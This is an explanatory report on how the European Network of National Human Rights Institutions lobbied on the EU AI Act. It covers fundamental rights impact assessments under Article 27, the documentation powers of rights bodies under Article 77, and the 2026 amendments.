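# ENNHRI and the EU AI Act: its case for fundamental-rights safeguards and a role for national human rights institutions

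## Who is ENNHRI, and when did it intervene in the AI Act?

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) brings together the independent public authorities that European states create to protect human rights at home. It was one of many bodies that lobbied the European Union over the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI systems. ENNHRI wanted organisations to assess the effect of risky AI systems on people's rights before using those systems. It also wanted wider bans, better remedies and a stronger oversight role for its members. Some of these proposals are now law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and ENNHRI had opposed several of the changes while lawmakers were debating them.

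### National human rights institutions

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is a public body that the state sets up by constitution or statute, and part of its job is to tell the state what it is doing wrong. It can do this only if the government cannot pressure it, so the United Nations has minimum standards for such bodies, the Paris Principles, which the General Assembly endorsed in 1993.

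ENNHRI and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, summarised the Principles in a joint statement of March 2026. Under the Principles, an NHRI must be independent, have a broad mandate to promote and protect all human rights, and be free to take up any rights issue it chooses. It must also report every year on human rights in its country and cooperate with others, including civil society. The Dutch NHRI, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the joint statement to the Dutch senate with its own submission, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

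Other NHRIs then check whether it meets these requirements. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes a system of peer review and accreditation that covers independence, effectiveness, resources, diversity and accountability. The accreditation committee also publishes interpretations of the Principles. The networks find the strongest wording on access to information in these interpretations, which require that an NHRI be free to inspect any document it needs without prior written notice. This requirement explains much of the later dispute over whether NHRIs may ask AI companies directly for their files.

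The work of NHRIs overlaps with that of other bodies, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies. If a city used software to pick out welfare claimants for fraud checks, a data protection authority would ask whether the city may lawfully process the claimants' personal data in this way. An equality body would ask whether the software singles out, say, women or people of migrant origin, and it could help a claimant bring a discrimination case. An NHRI could look into both questions, and also into the claimants' right to social assistance or to a fair hearing, because its mandate covers every fundamental right. But many NHRIs can only investigate, advise and report, whereas data protection authorities can issue binding orders and heavy fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

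Equality bodies and NHRIs also differ in their legal basis. Two EU directives of 2024 set binding minimum standards for the independence, resources and powers of equality bodies. NHRIs have no such directive and rely on the Paris Principles and a 2021 recommendation of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, which is separate from the EU. The distinction hardly matters in some countries, where one body does both jobs, as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission does.

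An NHRI has a mandate in law, whereas a campaign group is a private association that picks its own causes. ENNHRI and Equinet's *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes NHRIs as a bridge between government and civil society. When ENNHRI asks for stronger powers and more money for human rights oversight, it is asking partly on behalf of its own members, who have a stake in the outcome but also know better than most which powers and resources they lack.

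### The members of ENNHRI and Equinet

ENNHRI has nearly 50 members across Europe. The EU has only 27 member states, so many ENNHRI members work in countries where the AI Act does not apply. Equinet, with which ENNHRI has written joint papers, had 47 members in 2023. In those papers, the two networks claim to speak for "over 60" authorities in more than 40 states. This is well below the sum of their memberships, presumably because many bodies belong to both.

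Some of these bodies were working on AI before the Act gave them a role. Equinet and ENNHRI's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023) describes members handling complaints, advising businesses that develop AI, and working with governments to map where public authorities use it. It also notes that Dutch and French members had gathered evidence on how facial recognition affects equality. For most NHRIs, though, a formal role under the AI Act is new. FRA's overview of mandates as of 1 December 2024 lists it among additional tasks that are not typical of NHRIs.

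### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act borrows its design from product safety law, which also covers lifts and medical devices. The manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before it goes on sale, and a national regulator can step in afterwards if something is wrong. This approach relies heavily on technical standards. According to the introductory note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an AI system is presumed to comply if its developer follows the EU's harmonised standards.

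How much the Act demands depends on the risk:

- It bans a short list of practices outright.
- It puts most of its requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I of the Act names the product laws concerned) or because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and migration.
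- It requires openness about some other systems. A chatbot's users, for instance, should know that they are talking to a machine.
- It leaves most remaining systems alone.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises these models.

Duties under the Act also depend on each party's role. A firm that develops CV-sorting software and sells it under its own name is a provider. An employer that uses the software on job applications is a deployer (the Commission's 2021 proposal said "user"). The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that enforces the Act against both.

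This design made human rights bodies uneasy. An engineer can test a lift before anyone steps into it, but whether CV-sorting software discriminates depends a good deal on which employer uses it and on whom. Equinet and ENNHRI made this point in their joint statement of November 2023, and it is the reason for their demand that deployers as well as providers be required to assess risks to rights.

### What happened when

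An EU law of this kind starts as a Commission proposal. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from all three institutions then negotiate a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The table lists ENNHRI's papers alongside these steps.

| Date | The law | ENNHRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The Commission consults on its White Paper on AI until 14 June | Submission on the White Paper |
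| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | |
| April 2023 | | Joint statement with Equinet on a separate Council of Europe treaty on AI |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | |
| September 2023 | Trilogues under way | Common Position on the AI Act |
| November 2023 | Trilogues near their end | Joint statement with Equinet, plus a paper of key recommendations |
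| December 2023 | Political deal | |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the final Act | |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the final Act, which bears the date of its signing, 13 June | |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
| 2025 | | Statement on fundamental rights impact assessments |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments | |
| 12 March 2026 | | Joint statement with Equinet on the amendments |
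| 7 May 2026 | Deal on the amendments | |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law, enters into force | |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses | |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products | |

The right-hand column shows no known ENNHRI paper on the Act for three years after ENNHRI's submission on the Commission's White Paper. The White Paper was a policy paper that suggested rules for "high risk" AI in areas such as health and policing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission sets out data strategy, AI white paper* (2020) gives the consultation's closing date. In its 2025 statement, ENNHRI said it had "consistently called" for strong safeguards since the Act's conception, but the papers it cited were the White Paper submission, the Common Position and the November 2023 joint statement. No ENNHRI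 statement on the Act from 2021 or 2022 appears to be public.

Other organisations did make public appeals in those years. Twelve civil society groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, wrote to the Council's Czech presidency in October 2022, according to the European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights*. ENNHRI is not among the signatories the Forum names. It may still have been active, since officials can meet privately and NHRIs can press their own governments without publishing anything. The network was following the Act by April 2023, when it and Equinet cited the draft, and the complaints mechanism in the Council's version, as a model for the Council of Europe treaty.

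Still, the timing limits how much credit ENNHRI's papers deserve. Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023) reports that the whole Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, with trilogues due to start in late July. Equinet published its own recommendations that July. ENNHRI's Common Position followed in September, after Parliament and Council had fixed their opening positions. The Common Position therefore cannot be the source of any demand that was already in Parliament's text, though ENNHRI may have helped to keep such demands there.

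The papers' tone fits that stage of the process. In the Common Position, ENNHRI welcomed the Act's "upcoming adoption", called the Act ambitious and sought to improve it rather than stop it. In November the two networks mostly chose between existing drafts, asking negotiators to return to the Commission's way of classifying high-risk systems and to keep Parliament's version of impact assessments. Their other demands concerned cooperation between regulators, complaints, foundation models (then the term for large general-purpose models), biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

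In 2025, with the Act in force, ENNHRI addressed its next paper to the Commission, making ten recommendations on how deployers should carry out impact assessments. It also held a webinar on the subject on 10 April (Council of Europe, *CAI Chair participates in ENNHRI webinar on Fundamental Rights and Impact Assessments*, 2025).

Anyone who reads the 2023 papers next to the law will run into a numbering problem, because lawmakers renumbered the articles at the end. Article 5 (bans) and Article 6 (high-risk classification) kept their numbers. These did not:

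| Draft article | Final article | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 29a | 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment by deployers |
| 64 | 77 | Access to documentation for bodies that protect fundamental rights (paragraph 3 of the draft article) |
| 65 | 79 | Procedure for systems that present a risk, including the duty to inform those bodies |
| 68a | 85 | Right to lodge a complaint |
| 68c | 86 | Right to an explanation of an individual decision |

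### The 2026 amendments

The Commission proposed changing the Act before most of it had begun to apply. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025. It was one half of a "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The other half concerned data rules such as the GDPR.

This time the human rights bodies reacted fast. Less than three weeks later, the Irish commission (IHREC) told its government in *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) that it shared ENNHRI's and Equinet's concerns about the proposal. The networks' joint statement followed on 12 March 2026 with eight recommendations, five on the AI Act and three on the GDPR. They also objected that the European Commission had skipped an impact assessment on the ground that the changes were technical, when the networks thought several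 of them could seriously affect fundamental rights. One day later the Dutch NHRI sent the statement to its senate, ahead of a meeting with ministers about the Dutch negotiating position. This shows how members of the network can agree a text at European level and then each take it to their own national authorities.

The institutions struck a deal on 7 May, according to *AI Omnibus* (2026), a critical commentary by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a campaign group. The European Parliament announced its approval on 16 June in its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council had given its final approval by 29 June, when EUbusiness published *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal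 on 24 July and took effect three days later. The institutions hurried because the rules for Annex III systems would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August.

Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The Commission had proposed delaying them until it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Lawmakers removed that condition and kept the latest dates, which gave companies certainty but also meant the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

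ENNHRI and Equinet had wanted to keep the date of 2 August 2026 if at all possible. They argued that missing standards were a poor reason for delay, because providers' duties under the Act do not depend on voluntary standards and the Commission could have issued common specifications instead. Parliament and Council answered that late standards and late national regulators would raise costs and put the rules' effective application at risk. The networks seem to be right on the law, but the practical concern is harder to dismiss. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what the Act's requirements mean in practice, such as what counts as adequate data governance, and providers in several countries would have had no regulator to ask.

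The delay directly affects ENNHRI's main demand. Article 27, on impact assessments, is in the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed, so no deployer has to carry out an assessment under it before 2 December 2027. Article 77, on the powers of human rights bodies, is outside that part and applies from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to its type, it has to follow them only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the unchanged model. CV-sorting software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside those rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

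## What did ENNHRI want from impact assessments, and what does Article 27 require?

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a written assessment that an organisation makes before it starts using an AI system. It sets out whose rights the system could harm and what the organisation will do about it. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require one. It required providers to manage the risks of their systems, and organisations using those systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system worked, report risks and serious incidents, and keep logs. These organisations would also have had to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing of personal data.

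Members of the European Parliament called for a FRIA well before ENNHRI published its Common Position. In June 2022 Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs in charge of the file, called it a crucial point missing from the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. His Socialist group wanted an assessment before anyone used a high-risk system, and several other groups agreed. A year later Parliament added the requirement to its negotiating position as Article 29a.

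### ENNHRI's demands in 2023

The Common Position of September 2023 went much further than Parliament had. ENNHRI wanted providers as well as deployers to carry out some form of FRIA for every AI system. Systems below the high-risk level would need only a lighter assessment at regular intervals. Organisations would repeat assessments over the life of a system, involve the groups it affected and publish the results. ENNHRI also opposed using any system that turned out not to serve its purpose.

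ENNHRI's plan can be criticised as too broad, since even a spam filter would need some kind of assessment. But it would also cover harmful uses that fall outside Annex III, which is a fixed list. For example, it would require an assessment when a shop uses AI to charge different customers different prices. That use is not on the list, though it could lead to higher prices in poorer neighbourhoods.

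By November the demand was much narrower. Equinet and ENNHRI asked negotiators to adopt Parliament's version and keep its coverage of private companies and its input from equality bodies and NHRIs. They argued that the risk depends on how a deployer uses a system, and noted that products have badly harmed people's health in use even when the safety risks were known during development. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had warned a few weeks earlier that a provider's risk assessment might not match the situation in which a deployer later uses the system.

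Equinet and ENNHRI also had a practical reason to want FRIAs. People usually enforce their right to non-discrimination against the organisation that used the AI system, and the bodies that help them need evidence of what the system did. In their paper of key recommendations, the two networks said that such evidence is especially hard to get for AI and that FRIAs are indispensable for finding it.

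### The argument for leaving companies out

One compromise under discussion in the trilogues would have limited FRIAs to the public sector. Companies would instead have relied on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, then also a proposal, which requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains. This makes some sense, because a bank that already reviews its effect on human rights may gain little from repeating the review under another law.

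The networks replied that the directive required companies to collect less information than Parliament's FRIA did. They also warned of a "two-track system", in which a public body and a company would assess AI under different rules and the people affected would get different levels of protection.

The networks could have put this more strongly. The due diligence directive that the EU adopted in 2024 applied only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, and lawmakers have since narrowed it further. Most employers that might buy CV-sorting software are far smaller, and most private deployers would have had no due diligence duty under the directive. Due diligence also covers a company's activities as a whole, whereas a FRIA covers one system in one setting.

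### Article 27, step by step

Negotiators settled on something in between. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on the Commission's website, gives the wording of 2024.

The duty applies to high-risk systems on the Annex III list, except those used in critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the water supply. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, does not need a FRIA, even in a public hospital.

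Three groups of deployers must carry out an assessment:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, for which the Act's preamble gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples;
- anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Suppose a city's welfare agency buys software that recommends whether to grant housing benefit. Before it first uses the software, it has to write down six things:

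1. How it will use the system in its own procedures. Perhaps the software makes a recommendation and a caseworker decides.
2. For how long and how often it will use the system.
3. Which people and groups the system is likely to affect. Here that means applicants, but also their partners and children.
4. The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. The software might, for instance, wrongly reject people whose income changes from month to month.
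5. How staff will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions.
6. What the agency will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

In similar cases, the agency may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. Relying on the provider's assessment fits poorly with the reason for having FRIAs, which is that a provider cannot foresee every setting, but Parliament's version also allowed it. If the agency later considers any of the six elements out of date, it must update the information.

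The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results by submitting a completed template, which the AI Office must develop. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval or set a waiting period. Deployers may be exempt from notifying when an authority has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life.

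Article 27 does not mention publication either, but the Act's registration rules make summaries of some assessments public. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public section and do not have to supply the summary. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use.

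Enforcement is a weak point of Article 27. When lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, they left the article off the list of duties whose breach can bring a deployer a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Any penalty for skipping a FRIA therefore depended on national law.

### How Parliament's version differed

The European Parliament's Article 29a had the same basic design, but it reached more deployers and asked more of them.

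| | Parliament's Article 29a (2023) | Article 27 as adopted (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Every deployer of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, with the same exception |
| Legality | Deployer verifies that the use complies with fundamental rights law | No such check |
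| Harm to consider | Foreseeable impact on fundamental rights, specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people, harm to the environment | Specific risks of harm to the people and groups affected |
| Dealing with harm | Detailed plan to mitigate it | Measures for when risks materialise |
| If there is no adequate plan | Deployer must not use the system and must inform the provider and the regulator | No rule |
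| Outside input | Deployer notifies stakeholders, involves representatives of affected people as far as possible and allows six weeks for replies; small and medium-sized firms exempt | No duty |
| When things change | New assessment | Update of the information |
| Publication | Summary from public authorities and some designated companies | Summary from most public authorities, under the registration rules |

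The biggest loss is probably Parliament's ban on using a system without a mitigation plan. Under that ban, a welfare agency that found its software rejecting eligible people, and had no plan to prevent this, could not have used it. Under Article 27, the same agency can use the software once it has described the problem, explained how people may complain and submitted the form, although other law, such as the ban on discrimination, may still stop it.

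The networks' joint statement asked negotiators to keep the requirement for feedback from equality bodies, NHRIs and civil society, which slightly overstated what Parliament's text required. Article 29a named equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies and social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions), but not NHRIs or civil society groups. Because the list was open-ended, a deployer could have consulted an NHRI, but ENNHRI's members had no guaranteed place in the process.

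### Three deployers compared

Three organisations illustrate the difference in scope: the welfare agency, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, and a private retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants. All three uses are on the Annex III list. A provider can sometimes show that a listed system is not high-risk, in which case nobody has to carry out a FRIA. This example assumes that none of the three systems qualifies for that exemption.

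| Deployer | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament (2023) | Law (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare agency | No FRIA | FRIA | FRIA |
| Bank scoring credit | No FRIA | FRIA | FRIA |
| Retailer screening applicants | No FRIA | FRIA | No FRIA |

ENNHRI's September position would have covered all three, as well as the companies that built the software.

The retailer's case should bother ENNHRI most. If the city council bought the same screening software to hire office staff, it would have to carry out a FRIA because it is a public body. Someone who applied for both jobs would benefit from an assessment only in the council's case, though the software could discriminate in either. It is less clear whether a private hospital would have to assess software for hiring nurses. The hospital provides a public service, and Article 27 seems to cover everything on the Annex III list that such an organisation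 uses, but one could argue that hiring is not itself the public service.

The retailer will still very likely need a DPIA, because the software evaluates people and affects whether they get a job. The software's provider must also identify risks to fundamental rights as part of its risk management. Applicants therefore have some protection, but nobody has to examine how the software affects the full range of their rights in that particular company.

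### ENNHRI's ten recommendations of 2025

In 2025 ENNHRI welcomed Article 27 and tried to make it more effective through the Commission, which could shape fundamental rights impact assessments with a template and guidelines. ENNHRI asked for a public consultation on the template and for guidelines that would settle questions such as which private organisations count as providing public services.

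ENNHRI's most important recommendation was that FRIAs should prevent violations, which means that a deployer should first ask whether it needs an AI system at all. It pointed to the "zero questions" in HUDERIA, a method that the Council of Europe's Committee on AI developed for assessing the effects of AI on human rights: is AI the most appropriate solution, did the organisation consider alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did not use the system? ENNHRI also wanted deployers to include the cost of finding and correcting bias in this initial decision, because a system may look cheap only if they leave that cost out.

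As an example, ENNHRI reports that an assessment in Rotterdam concluded that a fraud detection system should not be used, because of doubts about whether it could be transparent and lawful enough. The assessment used the IAMA, a Dutch method for examining how algorithms affect human rights. ENNHRI gives the case only one sentence, and a single case cannot show how often assessments reach this conclusion, but it suggests that they can be more than paperwork. Under Article 27, however, a deployer could complete all six required elements without asking whether to use the system at all.

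ENNHRI also worried that organisations would hand the FRIA to their data protection officer to save effort, and asked for assessors with broader expertise in fundamental rights. It said they should measure harm against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the case law on both.

ENNHRI also wanted deployers to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which give more weight to a harm's severity than to its likelihood. The Act defines risk as a combination of the two, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. If benefit software often causes minor delays and very occasionally leaves a family without any income, a deployer that weighs severity and likelihood equally might rank the loss of income below the delays, whereas ENNHRI would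 want it to address the loss of income first.

ENNHRI asked for public registers containing the fullest possible version of each fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and national security. It based this request on the right to an effective remedy, since people cannot challenge a decision without the relevant information. The registers would contain much more than the summaries in the EU database and would also cover banks and insurers.

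ENNHRI's case was weaker where it presented some of its wishes as already in the Act. It relied on the preamble for the involvement of affected groups, but the preamble says only that deployers could involve them where appropriate. It cited the duty to update as support for periodic assessments, but that duty begins only when the deployer considers something out of date. Its example of harm to society as a whole was social media algorithms that promote extreme views. An ordinary social media feed is not on the Annex III list, so Article 27 would not require a FRIA for it.

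The Commission cannot use a template to add to the duties in Article 27. But deployers must submit the completed template, so they are likely to answer any question it contains. If the AI Office included the zero questions, many agencies would have to think about them for the first time, even though a poor answer would not legally prevent them from using the system.

### The template and the 2026 change

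Article 27 sets no deadline for the AI Office's template. Regulia, a compliance vendor, complains in its undated guide *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)* that the office had not published one. The guide says the duty starts in August, so it appears to predate the decision to postpone it to December 2027. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), still requires the AI Office to develop a template and adds a new feature to it. Without a template, deployers can write an assessment but cannot notify the authority in the way Article 27 requires.

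Under the 2024 wording, if a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already met part of the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA. Since July 2026, the deployer may instead refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA in its FRIA or copy them in, and the template must allow for this. The amendment did not change who must carry out an FRIA or the six elements it must cover.

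This seems a sensible way to save work, and it leaves the FRIA as a separate assessment, as ENNHRI wanted. A DPIA is stricter in some respects. It must examine whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, and an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. But a DPIA centres on personal data. If the welfare agency fills most of its FRIA with extracts from one, the assessment may cover data security in detail but barely address the right to social assistance. In January 2026 the EDPB (the board of Europe's data protection authorities) and the EDPS said that the EDPB and the Commission would issue joint guidelines later that year on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

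The Danish Institute for Human Rights (Denmark's NHRI) and ECNL have tried to fill the gap in practical guidance with *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*. The guide divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It is mainly for public authorities, though any organisation can use it.

Evidence suggests that deployers need the help. In December 2025, FRA (2025) reported, based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, that many people working with high-risk AI did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. FRA called for guidance that goes beyond privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, which is close to what ENNHRI had asked for. It also warned that self-assessment works only with independent, well-resourced oversight. Under Article 27, deployers report the results of their assessments to the market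 surveillance authority, but NHRIs do not automatically receive a copy.

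## What oversight role did ENNHRI seek, and what powers do its members have?

The market surveillance authority that receives a deployer's impact assessment may know a great deal about product safety but very little about discrimination or the right to social assistance. ENNHRI wanted its members to supply that knowledge. In the Common Position of September 2023, it asked for regulators to cooperate with NHRIs rather than merely coordinate them, which would let NHRIs keep their own agenda instead of leaving a regulator to decide when to call on them. It also asked for funding for this work and for training in fundamental rights for regulators' staff.

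By November, negotiators were also discussing an AI Office that would supervise foundation models. Equinet and ENNHRI pointed out that the proposed office lacked specific expertise in enforcing equality and fundamental rights. They wanted it to give their members access to the technical documentation it collected and to notify them whenever it found a risk to fundamental rights. The draft already gave national regulators similar duties, and the networks wanted the same at EU level.

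### What the Commission had already proposed

This mechanism was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Article 64(3) gave national bodies that enforce EU fundamental rights law access to documentation about Annex III systems, and each member state had to publish a list of these bodies. If the documents did not show whether someone had broken the law, a listed body could ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. The authority also had to inform the listed bodies of serious incidents and risks that involved fundamental rights.

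In *Proposal for AI Act* (2021), the Commission's Kilian Gross told national officials that these powers would strengthen the enforcement of fundamental rights, while market surveillance authorities would still enforce the Act itself. Only the market surveillance authorities would have a right to see training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. The law still divides responsibilities this way.

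The proposal covered part of ENNHRI's demand for training. It required national regulators to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of fundamental rights, among other subjects, and the final Act kept this requirement. But a regulator can meet it by hiring a few specialists, without training everyone else.

According to Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler's legal commentary *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2025), lawmakers moved the mechanism to Article 77 and changed it only slightly. They added a reference to non-discrimination and a right to receive documents in accessible language. Elsewhere in the Act, they gave regulators new duties to cooperate with and consult rights bodies.

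### How the 2024 version worked

The European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows the 2024 wording, which has four steps:

1. By 2 November 2024, each member state publishes a list of its Article 77 authorities and notifies it to the Commission and the other states.
2. An Article 77 authority may request any documentation that exists under the Act about an Annex III system, if it needs the documents for its mandate. It must inform the market surveillance authority of the request.
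3. If the documents are insufficient, it may make a reasoned request for technical testing. The market surveillance authority must organise the tests within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked for them.
4. The Article 77 authority must keep what it obtains confidential, under the same rules as other authorities.

Three other articles require the market surveillance authority to initiate contact with Article 77 authorities. Under Article 73(7), it must inform them when a provider reports a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Under Article 79(2), it must inform the relevant Article 77 authorities and cooperate fully with them if it identifies a risk to fundamental rights while evaluating a suspect system. Under Article 82(1), it must consult the relevant Article 77 authority before it concludes that a system is dangerous despite meeting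 all the Act's requirements and orders the company to act.

Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler doubt that rights bodies will use their powers much, because providers have to report problems only to market surveillance authorities. Article 73(7) partly addresses this by requiring those authorities to inform rights bodies, but they can only pass on problems they know about. If a provider doesn't notice or report that its software rejects disabled applicants, the NHRI will probably have to learn of the problem from the applicants themselves.

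The Act does not automatically make an NHRI an Article 77 authority. It does not empower these authorities to fine a company or order it to withdraw a system, and it sets aside no money for them. Member states must give market surveillance authorities adequate resources, but the Act does not require the same for Article 77 authorities.

Some ENNHRI members can argue for funding on other grounds. Ireland's IHREC, which is also an equality body, argued in December 2025 that the EU's 2024 directives on equality bodies oblige the state to pay for its new tasks. NHRIs that are not equality bodies cannot use this argument. Agence Europe's *National human rights institutions concerned about erosion of civic and democratic space* reports that most NHRIs in the EU described growing difficulties, including a lack of resources, in ENNHRI's June 2026 survey.

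### Which NHRIs have the role?

Article 77 does not make clear whether NHRIs qualify. It covers bodies that supervise or enforce obligations "under Union law protecting fundamental rights". Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler show that one could read this narrowly, as covering only bodies that EU law itself requires, such as data protection authorities. This would exclude NHRIs, which are established under national law. On a broader reading, any public body that protects rights in the EU Charter qualifies. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler prefer the broader reading because it fits the Act's purpose better, but they warn that member states may reach different conclusions.

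Paolucci notes in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* that many member states published at least part of their list of fundamental rights authorities by the deadline, but Italy did not. On 2 May 2025 the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) counted 210 authorities in 25 of the 27 member states. Euronews (2025) reported that the two missing countries were Italy and Hungary, and that Slovakia had named two authorities and Spain 22. A Commission spokesperson said it was working with governments towards a consistent understanding of whom to designate.

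NHRIs are a small part of that total. FRA's update on NHRI mandates counted 12 with the new task as of 1 December 2024, among the bodies that replied. ENNHRI counted at least 15 in early 2025. The later date and different method could easily explain the gap, since some governments were still completing their lists. By either count, many EU countries had not given an NHRI the role or had no NHRI. No count for 2026 appears to be public, although ENNHRI's *State of the rule of law in Europe* (2026) mentions that NHRIs took on new mandates under EU law during 2025.

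The designated bodies vary by country. Cyprus named its commissioner for administration and human rights, according to Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). In Ireland, IHREC is one of nine such bodies. The Dutch NHRI, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025), has used its new position to publish an overview for regulators and policymakers of how the Act protects fundamental rights.

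### The AI Office and the Advisory Forum

ENNHRI got much less at EU level. The final Act gives Article 77 authorities no right to the documentation that developers of general-purpose models prepare for the AI Office, and it does not require the office to notify them of risks to fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority that cannot complete an investigation can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the underlying model, but an NHRI would have to persuade that authority to make the request.

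Equinet and ENNHRI also wanted the independent experts who test foundation models to include people with expertise in equality and fundamental rights. The Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Its members must have expertise in AI, be independent and be able to do the work carefully, but they do not need expertise in equality or fundamental rights.

The 2026 amendments make the gap more important because the AI Office now directly supervises some AI systems built on general-purpose models, where the same company provides both. In an opinion on the Commission's proposal, the EDPB and EDPS welcomed a requirement that the office and the authorities applying the Act cooperate actively, and asked for close coordination with data protection authorities where privacy was at risk. The adopted law lets a market surveillance authority ask the AI Office to act against one of these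 systems, and the office must say within four months whether it will. NHRIs have no equivalent right, though a complaint can also prompt the office to use its powers.

ENNHRI has no guaranteed place on the Advisory Forum either. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. FRA has a permanent seat, as do the EU's cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations. The Commission appoints the other members from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. NHRIs are public authorities, so they don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

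### The dispute over going through the regulator

The 2024 wording did not specify whom an Article 77 authority should ask for documents, but it required the authority to inform the market surveillance authority of each request. That requirement would make little sense unless requests could go to someone else, such as the provider or deployer.

In late 2025 the Commission was drafting an interpretative note on how to apply Article 77. IHREC sent its government comments on 8 December, a day before national officials were due to discuss the draft. It found parts of the draft helpful, including the broad view of which EU laws count, but feared that other parts would weaken rights bodies' powers. It wanted the note to confirm that these bodies could contact companies directly where their national mandate allowed this. It also objected to any requirement that they give detailed reasons when asking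 for documents, because Article 77 requires a reasoned request only for testing.

IHREC wanted rights bodies that request documentation to choose between raw data and an accessible version, because a lawyer at an NHRI may be unable to make sense of raw technical files. It argued that documents nobody at the requesting body can understand are insufficient by definition and should therefore be grounds for testing. It also wanted the rights body to take part in every stage of testing. Otherwise, a company might test whether its software is accurate on average and never compare results for men and women.

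IHREC also wanted regulators to report serious incidents to rights bodies on the same or the next working day, and to refer possible risks before deciding whether to open a formal evaluation. Neither suggestion would take much effort, and early referral would help rights bodies know what to investigate. IHREC pointed out that Article 77 authorities have no direct access to the restricted parts of the EU database, which hinders work on policing and migration. It asked for sufficiently detailed summaries instead.

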